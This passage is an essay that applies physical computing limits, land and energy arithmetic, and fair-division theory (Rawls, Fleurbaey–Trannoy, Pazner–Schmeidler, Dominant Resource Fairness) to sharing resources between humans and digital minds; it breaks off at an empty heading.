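A real machine would run into trouble far below these ceilings. It would make errors, and removing them produces heat, which has to leave through the surface. Lloyd calculated that his laptop could get rid of about 7 × 10^40 erroneous bits a second, so it could afford only about one error in every ten billion operations. (His figure for each square metre is six times what his formula gives, but he multiplied it by the area of one face of a ten-centimetre cube instead of all six, so the total is right.)

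Even then, the one-kilogram laptop would need 4 × 10^26 watts of fresh energy, slightly more than the Sun puts out. Supplying that would mean converting more than four million tonnes of matter into energy every second.

Lloyd estimated that a kilogram of ordinary matter, storing one bit on each nucleus, could hold about 10^25 bits and do about 10^40 operations a second. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* gives a figure of 10^39 operations a second for a machine that works one step at a time. If Lloyd's computer made one error in every ten billion operations, and used only Landauer's minimum energy at room temperature to erase each error, it would give off 2.9 gigawatts of heat, about the electrical output of three large nuclear reactors. A ten-centimetre cube at 300 kelvin radiates about 28 watts, so a computer of that size cooled only by its own radiation could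 make no more than about one error in every 10^18 operations if it were to stay at that temperature.

Pumped water can carry heat away faster, but the heat still has to leave through a larger surface somewhere. Chips are already hard to cool. An H100 gives off 700 watts from 8 square centimetres of silicon, roughly ten times as much per square centimetre as an electric hob.

Signal speed also limits the laptop. Light takes a third of a nanosecond to cross it, and in that time each bit could flip about eight billion times, so most of the machine would have to work on separate problems. Compressing the laptop would shorten the delay, but only turning it into a black hole would remove the problem completely, and Lloyd estimated that a one-kilogram black hole would evaporate in about 10^-19 seconds. Moving data in and out would also be slow. At 10^12 bits a second, reading 10^23 bits once would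 take about 3,200 years, which Lloyd rounded up to 10,000 for reading and writing.

Signal delay also limits how widely a mind can spread. The brain's fastest fibres carry signals at about 100 metres a second, so a signal takes about 1.5 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres. Light travels 450 kilometres in that time, so a digital mind could spread its hardware across a small country and still send signals between its parts as quickly as a brain does. If it thought a thousand times faster, its hardware would have to fit within 450 metres to keep the delay in proportion to its speed of thought. A fast mind would therefore want its share of matter in one place, and a treaty that promised it a number of kilograms but didn't specify where could be of almost no use to it.

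| One kilogram used as | Speed (per second) | Memory (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Bremermann's conjectured limit | 2 × 10^50 bits | none given |
| Lloyd's ultimate laptop | 5.4 × 10^50 operations | 2.1 × 10^31 |
| Bekenstein's limit, in one litre | none given | 1.6 × 10^42 |
| A black hole | 5.4 × 10^50 operations | 3.8 × 10^16 |
| Atoms, one bit per nucleus | 10^40 operations | 10^25 |
| A server with H100 chips | 6 × 10^13 FLOP | varies |

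### What a digital mind would weigh

Nvidia's DGX H100, a server with eight H100 chips, weighs about 130 kilograms and draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, almost exactly the power of the reference digital mind. At their peak 16-bit speed, the chips do about 8 × 10^15 FLOP/s, or 16 kilograms of server for every 10^15 FLOP/s. The reference digital mind would therefore need about 160 kilograms of servers, two or three times the weight of a person.

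According to Lloyd, real computers fall far short of the physical limits because nearly all their energy is locked up in their mass and they use billions of electrons to store one bit. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) makes a similar point about speed, noting that each logic gate in a conventional computer moves millions of electrons. Using billions of electrons per bit does make storage more reliable, because the bit survives when a few electrons are lost.

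The servers are a small part of the total. By an often-quoted estimate, a data centre needs 27 tonnes of copper per megawatt, or 270 kilograms for this mind. Solar panels to power it would weigh another two tonnes or more, not counting batteries for the night. Making the chips uses far more material than ends up in them. Eric Williams and colleagues estimated in 2002 that a two-gram memory chip took about 1.7 kilograms of fuel and chemicals and 32 kilograms of water to make. The ratio may not hold for modern processors, which are very different.

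People need a lot of matter too. Someone who eats two kilograms of food a day eats more than 700 kilograms a year, while the digital mind uses about 30 kilograms of hardware a year if its server lasts five years. A house weighs many tonnes. Whether people or digital minds need more matter therefore depends on what we count for each, as with energy.

The campus that the company Crusoe has been building for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, was planned with about 4 million square feet of buildings for 1.2 gigawatts of power. That is about 3 square metres of floor space for every 10 kilowatts, or about 34 square metres of land if one counts the whole site of roughly 1,000 acres. An average home in England has about 40 square metres of floor space per person.

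### Cropland and solar farms

The world has about 1.6 billion hectares of cropland, or 0.2 hectares per person. Pasture adds another 0.4 hectares per person. These averages reflect present diets, and some of the crops feed animals or become fuel. A person who ate only wheat, grown at the world's average yield, would need about 0.06 hectares.

Solar farms produce about 5 watts per square metre of land in cloudy northern countries, averaged over the year, and about 10 in sunnier ones. At those rates, supplying the reference digital mind's 10 kilowatts would take 0.1 to 0.2 hectares. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found about 11 to 13 watts per square metre for American solar farms built by 2019, which would reduce the land needed to 0.08 or 0.09 hectares.

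So the digital mind uses a hundred times the human's food energy but about the same amount of land, or less. The reason is that crops are very bad at collecting energy. A person's 100 watts of food from 0.2 hectares is only 0.05 watts per square metre, so a solar farm collects at least a hundred times as much. (*Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* notes that the first steps of photosynthesis can run at the quantum speed limit. Being fast does not make wheat efficient.)

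| Claimant and source | Land needed |
|---|---|
| Human, cropland at world average | 2,000 m² |
| Human, wheat only | 600 m² |
| Digital mind, solar at 5 W/m² | 2,000 m² |
| Digital mind, solar at 10 W/m² | 1,000 m² |
| Digital mind, nuclear | 26 m² |
| Digital mind, computers and panels in orbit | almost none |

The nuclear figure comes from a life-cycle estimate by the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, which includes mining and puts nuclear power at about 0.3 square metres for each megawatt-hour a year. Suppose a treaty gave a human and a digital mind 0.2 hectares each. With solar power, the digital mind would have enough land to run itself and perhaps one other mind. With nuclear power, it could run about 34 reference minds, after counting its share of the data-centre site, while the human could still feed only one person.

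The human could use nuclear power as well. Growing wheat under electric lamps would take 3 to 10 kilowatts, as estimated in the section on energy certificates. That requires 8 to 26 square metres of land for nuclear power, plus room for the wheat. Few people would choose to live that way, and it would cost far more than ordinary farming.

A digital mind in orbit would need almost no land. A panel in constant sunlight might produce 300 watts per square metre, so the mind would need about 33 square metres of panel, plus the roughly 22 square metres of radiator calculated in the last section. In November 2025, Google announced Suncatcher, a research project on computers in orbit, and estimated that a panel in the right orbit could produce up to eight times as much energy as one on the ground. Rocket capacity would then be the scarce resource, and a treaty that measured everything in hectares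 would not count the digital mind's use of it.

Hectares are also a poor unit because land differs in what it can be used for. A solar farm can go in a desert where wheat won't grow, so the digital mind's tenth of a hectare needn't be cropland. But one reference mind for every living person, at 12 watts per square metre, would need an area about three-quarters the size of the Sahara. This figure doesn't account for the land's value to the people and animals already living there.

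### What a ceiling can do for a treaty

At least if welfare depends on computation, physical limits cap how much welfare a digital mind can get from a gram of matter. Humans therefore always keep some share under a rule that values both groups. If a digital mind could get unlimited welfare from a gram, a utilitarian would have to give it every gram.

Humans' share might not be worth much. Suppose a kilogram of atoms could run 10^24 reference minds, counting one operation per FLOP, and that a year is equally good for a person and a digital mind. A human body has a mass of about 65 kilograms, so digital minds would get 6.5 × 10^25 times as much welfare from each kilogram. The square-root formula from the section on the 99.99 per cent proposal would then give humans about one part in 6.5 × 10^25. If the Earth's entire mass were divided this way, humanity would receive about 92 grams.

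Calculating with present servers would give a very different share, because a kilogram of matter at its physical limit computes about 10^26 times as fast as a kilogram of server. Lloyd calculated that if computers kept doubling in speed every two years, they would take about 250 years to reach the ultimate laptop, and he thought this highly unlikely. A treaty based on the physical limit would give away matter today according to the speed of machines that may never be built.

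The physical limits also don't set a point at which a digital mind has enough. A human body can only use so much, as the technocrats argued, although rich people find plenty of other uses for matter. Sandberg and colleagues assume that for an advanced civilisation the value produced always rises with resources, possibly more than proportionally, because more matter can support more minds or more knowledge.

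This is true of a civilisation that wants as many minds as possible, but it need not be true of one mind. A digital mind that thinks at human speed and never forgets anything might fill 10^15 bytes, Sharma's figure for a brain's storage, every eighty years. At that rate, a kilogram that stored one bit per nucleus would last it about 100 billion years. (Sandberg and colleagues' estimate for a supercluster, 10^69 bits in 10^43 kilograms, allows ten times as many bits per kilogram.) Even with much worse storage, a very long life would not by itself use much matter.

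Digital minds' demand for matter, like their demand for energy, is open-ended because they can run faster and be copied. A treaty could therefore promise each existing digital mind enough matter to keep living at an agreed speed, much as it might promise each person enough food, and treat requests for faster thought or more copies separately. The negotiators would have to choose the speed themselves.

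## Rawls's primary goods: why several resources resist a single index

A treaty that promised each digital mind a quantity of matter would still have to deal separately with its electricity, its land and its legal rights. Negotiators could instead list all the relevant goods, weight each one, and add them up into one score, called an *index*. The philosopher John Rawls needed such an index to compare people, and his critics have debated since the 1970s whether anyone can build one.

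In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls argued that a society should allow inequalities only when they make its worst-off members better off, a rule he called the *difference principle*. To identify the worst-off, he compared people's shares of *primary goods* rather than their happiness. Primary goods are things that any rational person would want whatever else they want in life. His list includes rights and liberties, powers and opportunities, income and wealth, and the social conditions for self-respect.

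A list of primary goods for both humans and digital minds would have to differ from Rawls's. Both might want income and liberty, but they would spend the income on different things. Rawls left health and intelligence off his list because he saw them as natural goods, which society influences but doesn't hand out. This distinction fails for a digital mind, because whoever allots its processors and memory also determines how fast it thinks.

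### Whose weights?

Suppose bundle X contains 10 units of food and 10 of electricity, while bundle Y contains 4 of food and 30 of electricity. A human might give food a weight of 0.8 and electricity 0.2, so X scores 10 and Y scores 9.2. A digital mind with no use for food would give food a weight of 0 and electricity 1, so X scores 10 and Y scores 30.

Equal weights are not neutral, because they can rank the same bundles differently depending on the units. Here they put Y ahead by 17 to 10. But if we measure food in units one fifth the size, X has 50 units of food and Y has 20, and equal weights put X ahead by 30 to 25.

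Counting each good as a fraction of the total supply removes the units. Suppose X and Y hold the entire supply, and X has 71 per cent of the food and 25 per cent of the electricity. Adding up the fractions gives 0.96 for X and 1.04 for Y. If a new power station then supplies someone else with 20 units of electricity, X's score falls to 0.88 and Y's to 0.79, which puts X ahead. Market prices would also remove the units, but they depend on who has the money.

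Rawls thought he needed to weight the primary goods only for the worst-off group, and he proposed to do so by asking which combination of goods a typical member would prefer. Suppose a human and a digital mind each prefer their own bundle to the other's, so neither has a complaint. The digital mind is still worse off by the human's weights, so Rawls's method requires using the digital mind's weights. But the human is worse off by those, so the method requires switching back to the human's weights, and so on forever.

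Statisticians have a similar problem when they compare living costs between countries. Suppose a loaf costs $2 and a unit of electricity $4 in one country, and the prices are reversed in another. People buy more of what is cheaper, so the first country's typical basket is 20 loaves and 5 units of electricity, and the second's is 5 loaves and 20 units. Each basket costs $60 at home and $90 abroad, so whichever basket statisticians use, the other country appears 50 per cent more expensive.

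The usual remedy is to average the two answers. The economist Irving Fisher recommended the geometric mean, which here makes the countries equally expensive, and the World Bank's international price comparisons use averages of this kind. This is a reasonable compromise when the baskets overlap, as they do for most pairs of countries. The baskets of a human and a digital mind might hardly overlap, and in that case an average would not describe the living costs of either.

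### Claret and coagulant

In *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, the economist Arrow (1973) thought Rawls probably had to restrict comparisons to some list of goods. But if the list has more than one item, he argued, weighing the items against each other is "in principle as difficult as the problem of interpersonal comparability" that the list was supposed to avoid. And if Rawls could reduce everything to a single good, utilitarians could do the same. Arrow allowed that Rawls's theory needs less information than utilitarianism, because it requires knowing only who is worse off, not by how much.

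Arrow imagined one person who is satisfied with water and soy flour, and another who is desperate without fine old claret and plovers' eggs. If they have the same income, Rawls would count them as equally well off. Arrow also asked about a haemophiliac who needs about $4,000 of treatment a year to be nearly as safe from bleeding as other people. If equal income leaves this person worse off, Rawls would have to add health to the list of primary goods and find a way to weigh it against wealth.

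Amartya Sen proposed equalising capabilities, meaning what people are actually able to do and be, rather than primary goods. Ronald Dworkin proposed equalising the resources that people would buy in an imaginary auction.

A digital mind's need for electricity is partly like a haemophiliac's need for treatment and partly like a taste for claret. The reference digital mind needs at least 10 kilowatts to run at full speed, and it did not choose to be built that way. But its makers may have been able to build one that needed less. Ignoring the need in the index would penalise the mind for its makers' decisions, while allowing for it in full would reward the makers for building wasteful minds.

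Rawls never worked out how to weight the primary goods against one another. Wolff (2013), in *The Indexing Problem Part One*, points out that choosing between two arrangements is easy if one offers at least as much of every primary good and more of one. The choice becomes hard if one offers more opportunity but less wealth, and Wolff complains that Rawls admits we must then "rely on our intuitive capacities". Intuition may be good enough among people who lead similar lives, but it is a poor guide to how much electricity would compensate a digital mind for losing a legal right.

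### Why an index needs a common unit

Plott (1978), in *Rawls's Theory of Justice*, presented the difficulty of combining primary goods into a single index as an impossibility result. Allan Gibbard, in *Disparate Goods and Rawls' Difference Principle* (1979), complained that the difference principle gets its content from this index, yet Rawls gives no adequate directions for constructing it.

Somebody has to choose weights because otherwise one resource would always take priority over the other. Suppose people can't agree on a common unit for food and electricity, so the index can use only two facts about a pair of bundles: which has more food and which has more electricity. If it ranks a bundle with more food and less electricity above the other, it must do the same for every such pair. A bundle with 10.01 units of food and no electricity would then rank above one with 10 units of food and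 a million of electricity. If the index instead favors the bundle with more electricity, any gain in electricity outweighs any loss of food.

A tie doesn't help either. If X ties with Y, then Y must also tie with a bundle of 9 units of food and 9 of electricity, which has more food than Y but less electricity. X would then be exactly as good as a bundle that has less of both goods.

So one good has to have absolute priority over the other. Rawls accepted this for liberty because he thought people above a certain level of wealth would refuse to trade it for money. Absolute priority is much less attractive for food and electricity, because putting either one first would favour one kind of mind.

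### Two principles that cannot both hold

Perhaps one could judge divisions without an index, using principles that need no weights. Fleurbaey and Trannoy (2003) proved in *The impossibility of a Paretian egalitarian* that some of the most attractive principles conflict. Fleurbaey and Trannoy chose not to use prices as weights, partly because goods such as health and education often aren't for sale.

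One of these principles is the *Pareto principle*, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. Under this principle, if everybody prefers one division to another, the one they prefer is better.

Respecting both parties' preferences conflicts with the idea that it shouldn't matter who holds which bundle. By that idea, a division improves if the parties swap bundles and then both bundles grow. Suppose the human holds 10 units each of food and electricity, and the digital mind holds 4 of food and 30 of electricity. They swap, and each bundle gains half a unit of both goods. The human now has 4.5 of food and 30.5 of electricity, and the digital mind has 10.5 of each, but both would prefer their original bundles.

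One might respond that swapping was never a good idea for minds with such different needs. Fleurbaey and Trannoy therefore tried a more cautious principle about equality, adapted from the economists Arthur Pigou and Hugh Dalton. Under their *transfer principle*, if one mind has more of every good than another and gives the poorer mind some of its goods without reversing which of them has more, the new division is at least as good as the old one.

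The proof uses four divisions, each at least as good as the one before, which lead in a circle. Here is a version with numbers, in which the human cares only about food and the digital mind only about electricity:

| Division | Human | Digital mind | Why it is no worse than the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 food, 0 electricity | 9 food, 7 electricity | |
| 2 | 6 food, 3 electricity | 8 food, 4 electricity | The digital mind had more of both and gave some away |
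| 3 | 7 food, 9 electricity | 0 food, 5 electricity | Both prefer it |
| 4 | 4 food, 8 electricity | 3 food, 6 electricity | The human had more of both and gave some away |
| 1 again | 5 food, 0 electricity | 9 food, 7 electricity | Both prefer it |

From Division 2 to Division 3, the human's food rises from 6 to 7 and the digital mind's electricity from 4 to 5, so both are better off. Both also gain in going from Division 4 back to Division 1, as the human's food rises from 4 to 5 and the digital mind's electricity from 6 to 7. The two transfers keep the same party ahead in both goods, as the principle requires. Division 1 would therefore have to be better than itself, so no consistent ranking can satisfy both principles.

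Less extreme preferences produce the same circle, as long as each mind values a unit of its less useful good at no more than one eighth of a unit of the other. Milder differences require other numbers, but Fleurbaey and Trannoy show that a circle exists whenever two individuals have different preferences. It exists even among divisions that are close together, so limiting a treaty to small reforms wouldn't avoid it. If everyone has the same preferences, the two principles are compatible, so the problem comes from differences in preferences and not from having several goods.

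The total supply changes during the circle, from 14 units of food and 7 of electricity to 7 of food and 14 of electricity. With only two minds, the circle can't close unless the total changes. If the total were fixed, a mind with more than half of everything would never agree to a change that left it with less than half of everything, so the rich and poor minds couldn't change places.

A government can't count on this exception. When it decides whether a field should grow wheat or carry solar panels, it is choosing how much food and electricity there will be in total. Fleurbaey and Trannoy also prove that with three or more minds, the conflict returns even when the totals are fixed, because the other minds can trade with the first two and change the mix of goods that those two have between them.

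The conflict is sharpest when each party's main good is useless to the other, because a single step then produces a contradiction. Among people with slightly different tastes, it takes a circle of steps. In Division 3, the human could give the digital mind 3 of their 7 units of food and keep all their electricity. The human would still have more of both goods than the digital mind, so the transfer principle implies that the result is at least as good as Division 3. But the human would lose food that the digital mind can't eat, and nobody would gain.

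### Comparing only the clear cases

Gibbard proposed replacing the index with a *partial ordering* of people's prospects for opportunities, meaning a ranking that leaves some pairs unranked. For food and electricity, the simplest partial ordering ranks one bundle above another only if it has more of both, so it does not rank X against Y.

Fleurbaey and Trannoy discuss a test based on the same idea, called *no-domination*. A division passes if nobody has more of every good than somebody else. The test needs no weights and no information about preferences, but it rules out very few divisions. A division that gave the human one loaf and the digital mind all the world's electricity would pass, because the human has more bread.

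The test is also easy to game. A party could take nearly everything, give the other side slightly more of something worthless, and still pass. A stronger test, *no-envy*, requires that nobody would prefer anyone else's bundle. The one-loaf division would fail this test for a person who wanted heating and light. But no-envy judgments about transfers also conflict with the Pareto principle.

### Giving up one principle

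Giving up the transfer principle avoids conflict among parties who can trade, because nobody will block a change that everyone wants. But the Pareto principle alone does very little to ensure fairness. If one digital mind owned everything and wanted all of it, any change that helped someone else would harm that mind, so the principle would never favor a change.

A government that gives up the Pareto principle may sometimes have to refuse a change that everybody wants. In the example, it might keep the human and the digital mind at Division 2 for the sake of equality, even though both would prefer Division 3.

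Fleurbaey and Trannoy point out that their circle appears whichever principle comes first, so it isn't enough to use the other only to break ties, as the economist Koichi Tadenuma had suggested for a related conflict. They also doubt that a weaker Pareto principle would help and conjecture that the conflict would return unless the principle applied only where one bundle has more of everything.

They do think that it is sometimes right to set preferences aside, either because nobody has reliable information about them or because using them would be wrong. Many countries have no market in postgraduate education, so nobody knows what people would give up for it. The black market in kidneys shows what poor people would accept for one, but few people would want a government to use that information to judge poor people's welfare.

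Both reasons could apply to digital minds. Their makers might train them to report whatever preferences suited the makers. Even if the reports were honest, somebody would have designed the preferences, as with Shulman and Bostrom's mind that wants only a red button pressed. But a government that ignored preferences altogether would have to count bread as a benefit to a machine, unless it had at least some facts about what each kind of mind can use.

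### Equal by each party's own lights

The economists Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler proposed a third solution in 1978, called *egalitarian equivalence*. The parties first agree on a *reference bundle* r, which contains some of each good. Each party i then considers its actual bundle, x_i, and states the multiple of the reference that it would find exactly as good:

x_i is as good for party i as λ_i × r

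The division is equal if λ is the same for everyone. When it can't be equal, one can rank divisions by the lowest λ, which follows Rawls in attending to whoever is worst off.

This method suits humans and digital minds well because each party compares only its own bundle with multiples of the reference, so nobody has to compare a person's welfare with a machine's. It also respects the Pareto principle, because any change that both parties prefer raises both values of λ. Some transfers must therefore count as changes for the worse. With a reference of equal parts food and electricity, Divisions 1 and 3 in the example score 5 and Divisions 2 and 4 score 4, so both transfers make things worse by this measure.

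Other references give other rankings. The table gives the lowest λ in each division:

| Division | Reference: 1 food, 1 electricity | Reference: 2 food, 1 electricity | Reference: 1 food, 2 electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

When the reference contains more food, division 3 is best, and it gives the human the most food of the four. When the reference contains more electricity, division 1 is best, and it gives the digital mind the most electricity. A party gains from a reference that is rich in what it needs, because it then needs a larger bundle to match each multiple of the reference.

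### The reference bundle decides the shares

The effect is easier to judge with land. Suppose the human and the reference digital mind share a plot of 2,400 square metres. At the averages in the last section, a full diet takes 2,000 square metres of cropland, and 10 kilowatts takes 1,000 square metres of solar panels in a fairly sunny country, so the plot is too small for both. For simplicity, suppose also that the human wants only food from the plot and that the digital mind can use extra power to think faster.

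| Reference bundle | Land for the human | Human's diet | Digital mind's power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full diet and 5 kW | 1,920 m² | 96% | 4.8 kW |
| Full diet and 10 kW | 1,600 m² | 80% | 8 kW |
| Half a diet and 10 kW | 1,200 m² | 60% | 12 kW |
| A tenth of a diet and 10 kW | 400 m² | 20% | 20 kW |

Every row is an equal division by Pazner and Schmeidler's standard. The human's share of the land equals the fraction of the reference bundle's land that would go to growing its food. In the last row that is 200 square metres out of 1,200, or one sixth. The human starves while the digital mind runs at twice its normal speed.

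If the reference contains only electricity, the method fails for the human. A person who wants only food would prefer a crumb to any amount of electricity, so no multiple of the reference is exactly as good as any meal. By this measure, a human with a crumb is better off than the digital mind could ever be, so all the remaining land goes to solar panels. If lamps could turn electricity into wheat, some amount of electricity would be as good as a meal, but the human's share would then depend on the lamps' efficiency. A treaty that measured every claim in kilowatt-hours would in effect have chosen this reference, perhaps without anyone noticing.

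Pazner and Schmeidler suggested a reference bundle with the same proportions as the total supply. This seems fair when the supply is fixed, but it doesn't help when people can change what the land produces. Suppose the plot now has 600 square metres of wheat and 1,800 of solar panels, which provide 30 per cent of a diet and 18 kilowatts. If that output is the reference, the human has one reference bundle's worth of food and the digital mind has one reference bundle's worth of electricity, so the division is equal by this measure. The same would be true of any other split of the land between wheat and panels, so whoever controlled the plot first could justify keeping it as it was.

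Fleurbaey and Trannoy offer a related solution that also needs a reference, in this case fixed proportions of the goods. They imagine supplies of different sizes in those proportions, each of which could be divided efficiently with nobody having more of everything than anyone else. The score of an actual division is the largest supply that could be divided in this way without making anyone better off than they actually are. They accept that the score is only loosely connected with whether particular people have more than others, which they regard as a necessary consequence of respecting the Pareto principle.

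Another option is to build the reference from what each party needs, which is one full diet and 10 kilowatts, as in the second row of the land table. Both sides then get 80 per cent of their needs. But the makers of the digital mind can influence that reference. If they had built a mind that needed 20 kilowatts, the human's share of the plot would have fallen from two thirds to a half, and the human would have had 60 per cent of a full diet instead of 80. Humans would therefore want to fix the reference before anyone designed the mind.

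## Sharing processors and memory among unlike jobs: a rule that needs no exchange rate

Operators of computing clusters, groups of machines that many users share, face a practical version of the reference-bundle problem. One user's programs need mostly processors and another's need mostly memory, and nobody can say how many gigabytes a processor is worth. Operators used to avoid the question by dividing every machine into identical slots, each with a fixed amount of processing power and memory, and giving every job the same number of slots. A task that needed little memory wasted most of its slot's memory, while a task that needed a lot could overload the machine.

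*Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) proposed a rule that uses neither slots nor prices. For each user, the operator finds the resource that the user's tasks take the most of, as a fraction of total supply. This is the user's *dominant resource*, and the fraction of it the user holds is the *dominant share*. The rule raises everyone's dominant share at the same pace until a resource runs out.

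### Nine processors and 18 gigabytes

Suppose a cluster has 9 processors and 18 gigabytes (GB) of memory. Each of user A's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 GB, which is one ninth of the processors and two ninths of the memory, so A's dominant resource is memory. Each of user B's tasks needs 3 processors and 1 GB, or a third of the processors and an eighteenth of the memory, so B's is processors. If A runs *x* tasks and B runs *y*, the rule requires

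2x/9 = y/3

and the supplies require x + 3y ≤ 9 and 4x + y ≤ 18. The largest solution is three tasks for A and two for B. A holds 12 GB and B holds 6 processors, each two thirds of the supply. Four gigabytes are left over, but neither user can run a task on them without another processor.

A scheduler, the program that assigns tasks to machines, can reach this allocation one task at a time by always serving the user with the smaller dominant share. Metin (2025) traces the steps in *Precomputed Dominant Resource Fairness*. B goes first and reaches 1/3, A takes two tasks and reaches 4/9, B takes its second task and reaches 2/3, and A's third task brings it to 2/3 as well.

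Parkes, Procaccia and Shah (2015), in *Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness*, reduced the calculation to one line. They scale each user's needs so that the dominant one equals 1. A's needs become 1/2 for processors and 1 for memory, and B's become 1 and 1/6. These sum to 3/2 for processors and 7/6 for memory. Everyone's dominant share is 1 divided by the larger sum, which is again 2/3.

### Why lying doesn't pay

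Ghodsi and colleagues showed that the rule has four attractive properties. The proofs are short if every user needs some of every resource.

Nobody does worse than with an equal split. No scaled need is greater than 1, so with *n* users no sum can be greater than *n*, and everyone gets at least 1/*n* of their dominant resource, which is all an equal split would give them. In the example, an equal split would let A run 2.25 tasks and B 1.5.

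Nobody envies anyone else. A could run more tasks with B's bundle only if that bundle contained more than two thirds of the memory, and nobody holds more than two thirds of any resource.

Nobody can gain unless somebody else loses, because the rule stops only when a resource has run out, and everyone needs that resource.

The proof that lying doesn't help a user has two cases. If a lie doesn't raise the common share, the liar gets no more of their dominant resource than if they had been honest, and so can't run more tasks. If the lie raises the common share, all the other users get more of everything, including the resource that ran out when everyone was honest, which leaves less of it for the liar. For example, if A claimed to need only half a processor per task, the common share would rise to 0.8. A would get 14.4 GB but only 1.8 processors, enough for 1.8 tasks instead of 3. Parkes and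 colleagues proved that even a group of users who lie together can't all gain.

Market prices lack this protection, so a user can gain by overstating its needs. In their slides *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, Ghodsi and colleagues compare their rule with a market in which everyone starts with an equal share of every resource and trades. If both users are honest, A runs about 4.1 tasks and B about 1.6. If B claims to need 2 GB per task instead of 1, B runs 1.8 tasks.

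Equalizing the sum of each user's percentages of processors and memory also works badly. Suppose a cluster has 70 processors and 70 GB of memory, one user's tasks each need 2 processors and 2 GB, and another's each need 1 processor and 2 GB. Under this rule, the first user gets 43 per cent of the processors and 43 per cent of the memory, and would be better off taking half the cluster. The sum is an index with equal weights, like those in the last section.

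### What counts as fair on shared computers

Ghodsi and colleagues tested the rule in Mesos, software for sharing a cluster among several systems. Metin describes the rule as widely adopted. *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, a design note for the scheduler Kube-Batch, applies it to graphics processors as well as ordinary processors and memory.

Research computers mostly work differently. *FAIR-Compute* (Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues, 2026), a July report to a British network for national computing services, describes Slurm, a widely used scheduler that gives each waiting job a score. The score adds up how long the job has waited, how little its owner has used the machine lately, the job's size and its level of service, with weights that administrators choose. It is an index of claims on the machine rather than of goods, but the choice of weights matters in the same way. In the report's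 simulations of a crowded machine, the weights that gave the shortest average wait did not keep the machine busiest or treat accounts most evenly. No British operator could release usable records in time, so the simulated jobs were based on an American cluster.

Zachariadis and colleagues also found no agreed definition of fairness. Their interviewees and survey respondents variously took it to mean scientific merit, shares in proportion to funding, equal access, and support for national priorities. The survey had only ten respondents, mostly people who run or fund the machines, but interviewees disagreed too. None of the report's eight recommendations is to adopt Dominant Resource Fairness. The first is to collect consistent data, partly because operators charge for the time users reserve instead of the time they use, which rewards users for asking for too much.

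Ghodsi and colleagues mention an older case of such gaming, at a search company that gave users their own machines if they kept them about 80 per cent busy. Some users ran loops that did nothing, just to meet the target.

An exchange rate is also needed when users can move between machines, because Dominant Resource Fairness avoids the need for one only within a single pool. Zachariadis and colleagues recommend published conversion factors like those of the ACCESS programme.

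### Hectares and kilowatts

The rule can divide land and electricity in the same way. Suppose a settlement has 20 hectares of farmland and 1,000 kilowatts of imported power. Each human needs 0.2 hectares and 2.5 kilowatts, and each digital mind needs 10 kilowatts and almost no land. A human therefore takes 1 per cent of the land and 0.25 per cent of the power, while a digital mind takes 1 per cent of the power.

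If humans and digital minds each count as one claimant, the rule supports equal numbers of both. One human and one digital mind together use 12.5 kilowatts, so power runs out at 80 of each. The humans then hold 80 per cent of the land, and the digital minds hold the same share of the power. An equal split of both goods would support only 50 of each.

Nobody had to decide what a hectare is worth in kilowatts, compare a human's welfare with a machine's, or choose a unit. Fleurbaey and Trannoy's impossibility result doesn't apply, because the rule picks one division without ranking all the others.

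### Who counts as one claimant

If the digital minds register as two claimants instead of one, the scaled needs for power add up to 2.25 instead of 1.25, so every claimant's dominant share falls from 80 per cent to 44 per cent. The humans get 44 per cent of the land, enough for 44 people. The two digital claimants together get 89 per cent of the power, enough for 89 minds. The proof that claimants can't gain by lying about their needs doesn't protect the humans here, because no digital mind has lied about what it needs.

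| Human claimants | Digital claimants | Humans supported | Digital minds supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 80 | 80 |
| 1 | 2 | 44 | 89 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 98 |
| 2 | 1 | 100 | 50 |

The guarantee that nobody does worse than with an equal split still holds in every row, but once there are eleven claimants, an equal split gives each an eleventh of everything. In the third row, 18 of the 20 hectares lie idle because no power is left for the people who could farm them.

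A company can decide who gets an account on its cluster, but digital minds that can copy themselves could easily create new claimants, as they could under a basic income. Parkes and colleagues extended the rule to claimants with different weights, so a treaty could give humans and digital minds half the total weight each, and the result would stay at 80 and 80 however many register. But the weights in their version reflect what each user contributed to the pool. For a treaty, somebody would have to choose them on other grounds, which is the kind of choice the rule was supposed to avoid.

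In the last row of the table, with two human claimants, land runs out first and 250 kilowatts are left over. The digital minds can't use that power if each needs any land, however little. If they needed none, for example because their computers were in orbit, they would get the leftover power too, and 75 would run instead of 50. Parkes and colleagues point out this jump between tiny and zero needs, and handle it by running the rule again for those who need only what is left. A treaty would have to specify whether a few square metres under a data centre count as zero.

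### What goes on the list

The result also depends on how much of each resource the settlement has. If it acquires another 20 hectares of farmland, each human takes only half a per cent of the land, so the rule allows two humans for every digital mind. Power now runs out at 133 humans and 67 digital minds. The extra land, which digital minds don't use, has reduced their number by 13. Ghodsi and colleagues note that no rule can avoid such losses if it also wastes nothing and guarantees everyone at least what an equal split would give them.

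If the extra 20 hectares are desert but the treaty lists all the hectares as "land", the arithmetic is the same, and the humans receive power for 133 people although the farmland can feed only 100. Humans would therefore want the treaty to count as much useless land as possible, while digital minds would want it to list cropland separately.

Leaving a scarce good off the list causes a different problem. Suppose the settlement has only enough chips for 50 digital minds. If chips are on the list, the rule supports 100 humans and 50 digital minds. If they aren't, the rule gives the digital minds enough power for 80, although only 50 can run, and supports 20 fewer humans.

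A treaty could list all regions' resources together or make a separate list for each region, and the choice affects how efficient the rule is. Wei Wang, an engineer who adapted the rule to clusters of unequal machines, found that applying it to each machine separately is very inefficient. Dividing each region's land and power separately would be wasteful for the same reason, since a sunny region might have little farmland and a fertile one little power.

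### When needs are not fixed

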